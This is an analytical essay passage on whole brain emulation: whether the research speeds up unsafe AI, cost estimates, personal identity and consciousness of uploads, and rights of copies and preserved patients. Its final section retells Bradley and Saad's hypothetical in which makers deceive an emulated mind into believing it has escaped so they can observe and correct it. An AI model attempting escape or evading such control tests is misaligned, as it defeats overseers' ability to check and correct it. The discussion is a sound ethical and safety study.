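### The spillover objection

Salamon had raised the same worry, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also help brain-like AI. Benson-Tilsen develops it into a full argument in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Researchers will learn to model the brain piece by piece, so they will have partial emulations long before a whole one. A partial emulation here means anything that captures some of what makes brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron. AI developers can combine such pieces with machine learning and don't need the result to be human, but a safe emulation needs nearly every piece to be right. The research will therefore strengthen inhuman AI well before it produces a trustworthy copy of a person.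 Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and that research is much more likely to stop in that range than to get past it.

Suppose a team has emulated a mouse brain and is working towards a human one. Someone else could make the emulated mouse cortex many times larger and train it on tasks no mouse ever faced. The team may do something similar by accident. If it can't measure how neurons change over a day, it may fill in the missing rules for those changes by training the model until it performs well. Rules that work are easier to find than the rules human brains use, so this training makes the model more capable but doesn't bring it closer to a human brain.

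One defense of emulation is that it copies the brain without explaining it. In the 2019 discussion that Wiley summarizes, Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the emulation nonprofit Carboncopies, concluded that emulation research might not help AI much because it depends more on low-level details of neurons than on the brain's algorithms. Benson-Tilsen and Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI and the essay's main critic, both doubt that anyone could succeed by copying alone. Byrnes points out that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time by simulating each transistor in the original machine. If they are right, emulating a brain would require understanding thought, contrary to the hope expressed in the Roadmap, and this defense would fail.

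Byrnes agrees that projects aiming for a complete human emulation are probably harmful, but wants an exception for connectomics. In his view the cortex mostly runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which tens of thousands of papers have already examined, so a full wiring map would add little that AI developers could use. The map would show what an animal knows rather than how it learns. Innate drives such as compassion and loneliness depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. At the present rate of about ten groups a year, characterizing them all would take scientists centuries. A connectome could show which groups to study first, and Byrnes thinks the results could help engineers design AI with kinder motives. Benson-Tilsen accepts "a little bit" that connectomics may be an exception.

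Another critic in the same discussion replied that AI companies are advancing so quickly that anything they took from brain research would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that this undermines the whole plan, because emulations can protect people from AI only if they have some important ability that AI lacks. If they do, researchers must have put that ability into a computer before finishing the emulation, and others could have taken it from there.

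This is a strong answer, but it doesn't show how large the harm would be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The two positions are compatible because Benson-Tilsen has in mind a project that comes close to success, while the memo's estimate is for an ordinary investment that probably wouldn't come close. It is therefore hard to condemn modest mapping projects on these grounds, but supporters of a crash program would have to answer the objection.

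### What the Foresight workshops estimated

The 2023 workshop did not settle the question. Foresight Institute records the argument that emulations might help solve alignment and the opposing concern that understanding human cognition might speed up AI. Robert McIntyre, whose team won the preservation prize, suggested that uploading a human might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than AGI. Participants also planned a new version of the Roadmap for 2024.

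The second workshop drew about sixty people in May 2024 and produced rough estimates for several ways of using brain science to make AI safer.

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed human emulation | $2–4 billion | About 10 years |
| Low-fidelity model of a mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Low-fidelity model of a macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Low-fidelity model of a human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
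| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| AI with social traits modeled on the brain's | $1 million for initial work | 3 years |

Rao describes these as ballpark figures on which the participants did not all agree. The working group on low-fidelity models estimated up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model, not 7. Max Schons is much more cautious than McIntyre or the workshop. In a passage the 2026 memo quotes from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, and that the date could be off by 20 to 50 years.

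The low-fidelity models look cheaper partly because they would reproduce less of the brain. Engineers would train them on brain recordings and behavior instead of rebuilding the brain's wiring, which makes them closer to simulations than to emulations. The argument that emulations would inherit human values is much weaker for these models, because a model can match someone's behavior in recorded situations and still act differently in new ones. Participants listed this problem among the risks.

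Foresight still argues for emulation mainly on safety grounds. It offers grants for emulations that would be easier to align than other AI, and its *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) again presents neurotechnology as a possible answer to the threat from AI. Other groups emphasize different benefits. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) recommends using brain models to study disease and cognition and to "reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computational problems". This last use is close to what the spillover objection predicts. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, goes further. One of its neuroscientists has said that it wants to collect data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

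### If AI comes first

AI is so far ahead of emulation that it may be more useful to ask how AI could help emulation. The clearest example is tracing neurons. In the largest sample of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the tracing software's errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, and capable AI could take over that work. AI could also design experiments and improve the models of neurons.

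The physical work would still take time. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can test them. A careful team would scan and emulate at least one mouse before risking a person. Chemically preparing a human brain takes several weeks, however many machines are available. The memo puts the gap between AGI and the first human emulation at roughly six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically at over a year. Scanning a human brain within one year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a type nobody yet makes in such numbers.

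Emulations could still contribute to safety if governments paused AI development while researchers built them. The memo's estimate is that $100 million spent now would bring emulations forward by only 0.3 months. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulations take 12 months to build. The earlier date matters only if the pause lasts until the emulations are ready but would have collapsed within the next 0.3 months, which has a probability of about

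0.3h × exp(−12h)

This peaks at about 0.9 percent, when h is 1/12. Funding emulation research now in the hope of making AI safer is therefore a poor bet, even for someone who expects a pause.

Preserved people don't need emulation to arrive before advanced AI. One commenter under Benson-Tilsen's essay, who is interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive preserved people, expects it mostly after "some serious AI transitions", or never if humanity does not survive those transitions.

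Waiting has an advantage because a scan destroys the brain. If the scan misses a molecule that later proves important, nobody can go back for it. Patients can stay in storage until researchers have found such mistakes in mice.

Preserved patients need their storage to last, which affects how much they should want AI to slow down. If storage had, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a ten-year delay in AI would reduce a patient's chance of revival by almost a tenth (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If civilization had an 80 percent chance of surviving the arrival of AI, the delay would be worth it to the patient only if it raised that chance above about 88 percent. A brain embedded in plastic would survive a loss of refrigeration better than one in cold storage, but both need an organization that still exists after advanced AI arrives and is willing to pay for the scan.

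## Personal identity and the moral status of uploaded minds

If someone pays for the scan and runs the resulting program, the patient's family will want to know whether the upload is conscious, whether it is the person they knew, and what they owe it. The answer to one question may not settle the others. An upload might be conscious but be a new person with the patient's memories, who would deserve good treatment even though the patient had died. The foundation's program depends on both consciousness and personal continuity (the Roadmap's criteria 6b and 6c), because few people would pay for decades of storage to create someone else.

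### Hayworth's theory of the self

Hayworth wrote *Killed by bad philosophy* for people who accept the science of uploading but feel that the upload would not really be them. He divides the self in two. The "POVself" (for "point of view") is whatever a person is experiencing at a given moment. The "MEMself" is everything the person has learned, including facts, life events, skills, habits of reaction and ways of perceiving, which the brain stores mostly in its synaptic connections. He defines both by the information they contain, so it doesn't matter which neurons carry that information.

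He argues that the POVself contains almost nothing unique to one person. Ken feeling happy is more like his friend John feeling happy than like Ken feeling sad. The POVself also knows very little about the MEMself. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke in Wernicke's area, which the brain needs to understand speech, and notice nothing until his wife spoke to him at home. Patients with hemineglect, caused by damage to the right parietal cortex, lose awareness of the left side of their world and often don't realize it. Clive Wearing, whose brain damage destroyed his memories of events and his ability to form new ones, filled notebooks with claims that this was the first moment he had been alive, crossing out each claim a few minutes later and writing another. But while he played the piano, he behaved normally and seemed unaware that anything was missing.

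Hayworth explains the feeling of a constant, unique "me" as an illusion like the one that makes the whole visual field look sharp. The eye sees fine detail only in an area about twice the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, but it can turn to any spot within 300 milliseconds, so the brain represents the entire scene as clear. People can recall memories almost as quickly, so the brain represents them as always present. If what makes a person unique is the stored MEMself, then an upload with it will feel like the same person from the inside, and will be that person.

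The medical cases show that people are bad at noticing what they have lost. They don't show that memory makes someone the same person, and Wearing's case fits that claim poorly, since few people would say that he died when he lost his past, though Hayworth could reply that Wearing's skills and habits survived. The cases also weaken self-report as a test of identity, which supporters of uploading rely on. Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, predicts that most people will accept that preservation keeps identity once the first emulated human reports being the same person. But hemineglect patients also report that nothing has changed, and an upload with the patient's memories would claim to be the patient whether or not it was.

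Hayworth's main thought experiment involves a machine that copies people perfectly. A researcher pricks John's arm with a pin and says it will happen again in ten minutes. John is anxious, because the person in pain will be him. The researcher offers to copy John and prick only one of the two, and asks which one. John, who helped build the machine, answers that logically it makes no difference. After the copying, neither man can tell who is the original. The researcher says that John A will get the pin. John A is afraid. John B is visibly relieved, although he feels for John A as he would for a close brother and offers to take his place. Hayworth concludes that people are illogical about the self, because their instinct to protect a single body evolved when no self had more than one.

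Yet both of John's answers can be reasonable. Before the copying, he has two futures and the same relation to each. Afterwards each John has only one, and John A fears a pain that only he will feel. John A's present brain state will cause his own state in ten minutes but not John B's, so he has a closer tie to his own future than the shared atoms that Hayworth says are the only difference. Someone who favors uploading can accept this, because a similar causal chain connects the original John to both men. The experiment makes special concern for one body hard to justify, but it doesn't establish that a copy is the original. A reader who finds self-concern irrational could just as well conclude that survival matters less than people think.

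Hayworth partly concedes the point. He writes that science supplies facts, not value judgments, so each person has to decide what to count as the "true self". Someone who chooses the POVself, which everyone shares, can regard personal death as meaningless, a view he compares to the Advaita Vedanta school of Hindu philosophy. He gives some weight to both views. But if each person can choose, someone who declines preservation has not made a factual mistake, and the charge of "bad philosophy" is much weaker.

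### One patient, two uploads

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues against the idea that a person could move into a computer. If a technician can load a brain scan into one computer, the technician can load it into two. Each upload would have the patient's memories for exactly the same reason, so if one is the patient, both are. But one thing cannot be two things:

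if x = y and x = z, then y = z

The two uploads are two people, so they cannot both be the patient, and nothing could make one of them the patient rather than the other.

A common reply is that people survive through psychological continuity only if it doesn't branch. If there were one upload, it would be the patient, but if there were two, neither would be. Olson objects that a second copy has no effect on the first, so it is hard to see how it could turn survival into death. The rule has stranger results if scanning leaves the brain unharmed. The patient would get up from the scanner, but once an upload started running, two beings would be psychologically continuous with the patient, who would therefore have ceased to exist. If Martians were secretly scanning Olson's brain, he could die in mid-sentence without his replacement or anyone else noticing.

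In another of Olson's examples, two societies each own a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica it can question about his work, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to run the same scan in the same way, so there would be no difference between bringing him back and copying him. Olson treats these puzzles as symptoms of a deeper problem, since they apply equally to *Star Trek* teleporters.

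Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, offers one account of what that problem might be. He argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. A replica of the Rosetta Stone carries the same text but is a different stone, so an upload would be another instance of the person only if a person is like the text. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, takes the middle position that uploading loses the individual "token" but saves the "type", which may be worth the loss.

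Cerullo accepts the branching and argues that both uploads continue the patient. His best evidence comes from patients who have lived on after surgeons removed half of the brain, since nobody doubts that they remained the same people. In other patients, surgeons have cut the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves, and tests suggest that these patients have two separate centers of consciousness. If either half alone would have continued the person, the presence of the other half should not prevent it. Otherwise, if doctors froze the left half, the patient's survival in the right half might depend on whether they ever thawed the left. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends the same position for a patient who stays awake while being copied.

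This avoids Olson's contradiction only by giving up ordinary identity, in which one thing cannot become two. Cerullo replaces it with continuity of consciousness, which he defines as experience continuing within the same entity, but Olson disputes that the upload is the same entity.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate, thought that people should stop worrying about identity. In his view, what matters in survival is that memories and character continue, and they can continue in two people at once. Cerullo objects that this leaves out consciousness. That seems unfair to Parfit, who denied that a person is anything more than a brain, a body and a series of experiences, but did not deny the experiences. For someone considering preservation, Parfit's position is the most useful of these because it doesn't require Olson to be wrong. A patient could reasonably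 want an upload to continue their projects and relationships even if, strictly speaking, it would be someone else. Parfit's position offers less comfort to a patient who mainly wants to wake up.

### Would an upload be conscious?

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that an uploaded mind would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace all of a patient's neurons, one at a time, with tiny devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Because each device does the same job, the patient behaves normally throughout and goes on describing the red of a tomato as vivid. If the finished machine had no experience, then either consciousness vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, or it faded gradually while the patient insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that consciousness depends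 on how the parts of a system work together, whatever they are made of.

In a second version, the surgeons keep the neurons that handle vision and add a switch that selects either them or the devices. If the devices produced no experience, flipping the switch back and forth would make the patient's visual experience disappear and return, but the patient could never remark on it.

Hayworth's own examples make this result a little less absurd than it sounds, since hemineglect patients overlook enormous gaps in what they perceive. The comparison is imperfect because those patients fail simple tests, while Chalmers's patient would pass every one. A more practical limitation is that the argument assumes a perfect functional copy, so it gives much less assurance about an upload whose makers had to estimate many of its synapses.

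Others think consciousness depends on the brain's physical material. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and that this hardware may be essential. Chomanski infers that an emulation would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail. But if the hardware is essential, adding detail to the software would not make the emulation conscious.

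Integrated information theory raises a similar doubt for a different reason. It says consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. Chalmers's devices replace the neurons and have the same effects on their neighbors, so a supporter of the theory could accept that the patient stays conscious. But if engineers then moved everything onto an ordinary computer, its circuits would update the model in small steps and be connected nothing like a brain. Under the theory, the program might then behave exactly like the patient while experiencing nothing.

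Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think the case for this theory is weak and biological views are poorly supported. They cite a 2020 survey in which 50 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22 percent rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67 percent thought machines could be conscious and 12 percent thought they could not. Both surveys asked about machines in general, and an accurate copy of a human brain is a stronger candidate than most. Long (2023), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Strategy @ WBE Workshop 2023*, calls emulations an "easy case" for AI welfare because they are so similar to humans.

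Building a human emulation might not settle the dispute. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that philosophers may need one they can ask whether it is conscious and in pain. But an accurate emulation would give the same answers as the original person under all of these theories, so its answers could not show which was right.

### Treating an emulation like its original

Because the question may stay open for a long time, Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed a rule for acting without an answer. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the rule is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg adds a psychological reason for caution, which is that researchers who have decided that something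 doesn't matter have a motive not to change their minds.

Under the rule, pinching an emulated mouse's tail requires the same justification as pinching a live one's. Sandberg suggests giving such animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Either would help in a drug study unrelated to pain. But leaving out the pain system would be a problem for a team using mice to check its methods before emulating a person, because the mouse would no longer be a complete test. Caution also has a drawback if emulated mice feel nothing, because it prevents experiments in which they could have replaced live animals.

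The rule is harder to apply to damaged emulations. Sandberg expects that flawed early scans could produce human emulations with brain damage. He argues that if doctors may not end the life of a person in the same condition, researchers may not switch off the emulation. Researchers could then be left with many emulated "patients" who use expensive computers, have no further research value and have no realistic chance of a cure.

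Researchers could pause a confused or frightened emulation, an option hospitals don't have with patients, and restart it from its saved state once they understood the fault. The emulation would experience no delay. But a pause that nobody ends amounts to deletion, which is why BioEdge raises the possibility of a right to be run from time to time. Researchers might also be tempted to discard the damaged emulation and run a corrected one from the same scan. That could be a successful second attempt for the preserved patient, but the damaged emulation may have lived for months by then and would lose everything it had experienced.

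### Copies that last an hour

An emulation with backups can also die in part. Sandberg's example in Live Science is an emulation that is destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last backup. Hanson's spurs, which are copies made for a single task, are a harder case because they are routine. Suppose an em starts a copy at noon to check a contract, and the copy ends at one o'clock. By Hayworth's account, almost the whole MEMself continues in the original and only an hour of memories is lost, much as if a drug had erased them. If Olson is right about copies, the copy was a new person who came into existence at noon with a lifetime of apparent memories and plans, and who died an hour later.

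The em agreed to the arrangement beforehand, and the spur remembers agreeing. But John was also indifferent until he learned that he was John A. A spur that learns at 12:55 that it is the copy may reasonably change its mind, so consent would mean little unless the spur could withdraw it. Firms could meet that condition by saving spurs instead of deleting them. Like the foundation's preserved patients, saved spurs would have their information intact but would depend on someone deciding to run them. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, because someone still has to ensure that nobody destroys them.

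That dependence is Chomanski's main concern. Anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or secretly copy an emulation, which leaves it as helpless as a small child, perhaps for its entire existence. To judge whether creating such a being is wrong, he imagines a genie who offers a man a deal. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but an implanted device will let the man control the child's mind or kill it. Accepting is permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in a world of cruel people. Chomanski concludes that the answer depends mostly on institutions. He prefers several competing ones to a single authority, because an emulation that can move to another host depends less on its current one.

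Copying also causes problems for voting. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. If every copy had a vote, a rich candidate could get a majority by paying for copies. Dividing the original's vote among the copies would prevent that, but would be unfair to a copy that had lived its own life for 20 years. A waiting period before each copy gained a full vote would deal with both problems, but would leave short-lived copies, known as spurs, with no vote at all. Sandberg lists similar puzzles about whether a contract binds both copies of a person who signed it, and whether an inactive backup owns a share of the property.

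### The Bill of Preservation Rights

The "Bill of Preservation Rights" in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Our Vision* calls for every major hospital to be ready to preserve terminal patients who ask for it. Preservation would always be voluntary, and nobody would go without it for lack of money. Preserved people would have many, though not all, of the rights that patients who are unconscious for a long time have today, and no one could remove them from storage because their funds had run out. According to Cerullo, they currently have no rights because the law treats frozen bodies as anatomical donations.

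Patients could also leave legally enforceable instructions for when revival became technically possible. They could refuse revival in circumstances they had listed in advance, or choose partial revival ("memory donation"), which would pass on their memories without bringing back a self-aware person. They could also keep some assets in trust, to reclaim on waking or to pay for an earlier revival, up to limits that governments would set and revise. These provisions would give someone a duty to revive even patients whom no employer wants. Cerullo is less firm in his article for the foundation, where he reassures critics that society can always delay revivals until the economy can support them.

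Both special options are difficult to carry out. Retrieving memories might require running a large part of the brain, and by Sandberg's rule that part could already be someone who deserves care. A patient's list of unacceptable circumstances will be out of date after a century. The obvious way to find out what the patient would want now is to start the emulation and ask, but the patient may have refused this. If the emulation then wants to go on living, the old instructions are a poor reason to delete it.

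The bill's provisions end at revival. It gives a revived person no protection against copying, editing, pausing or deletion, and no right to vote, to refuse work or to move to another computer. It also doesn't settle who owns the scan, or which upload inherits the trust if someone runs the scan twice. These gaps matter because some patients would give up part of their lives for this future. The Brain Preservation Foundation takes no position on assisted dying, but it wants patients to be able to combine it with preservation where it is legal. It also wants ethicists to consider allowing this more than six months before expected death, so that people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, could be preserved before the illness destroys the memories they hope to save.

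### Making an emulation safe

A revived person would also meet people who were afraid of them. Bradley and Saad illustrate what could follow with the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds in 2080 from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she will never threaten humanity, her makers let her believe she has escaped, watch what she does, then erase her memory and adjust her brain if they dislike it. They use stress and fear to train her out of unwanted thoughts, delete many versions of her, and sell her labor.

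The paper lists ten wrongs in this treatment: creating her for use, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving, brainwashing, spying on, exploiting and confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any political voice. Several are hard to avoid because the safety tests depend on them. For example, a test of how Emma behaves when she thinks she is free works only if that belief is false. Her consent can't justify the process, because the process shapes her to consent. Nor can the company make up for it by giving her pleasant experiences. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's remark that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to steal $1,000 from her.

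In the story, one stage of testing fits about 10 million subjective years into just under two calendar years, which would take roughly a million copies running at once at five times human speed. The moral argument doesn't depend on such a large scale. Bradley and Saad hold that even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would require a justification.

Emma's case is worse than a preserved patient's would be because she is not an upload of any one person. A patient would already have settled values that nobody had to train into them, and could have agreed to some monitoring before being preserved. But anyone planning to use fast, copyable emulations as safety researchers would have good reason to test them as Emma's makers tested her, including by deceiving them. A patient could agree to such tests in advance only in general terms, and the foundation's bill would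 give them no right to withdraw that agreement after waking.
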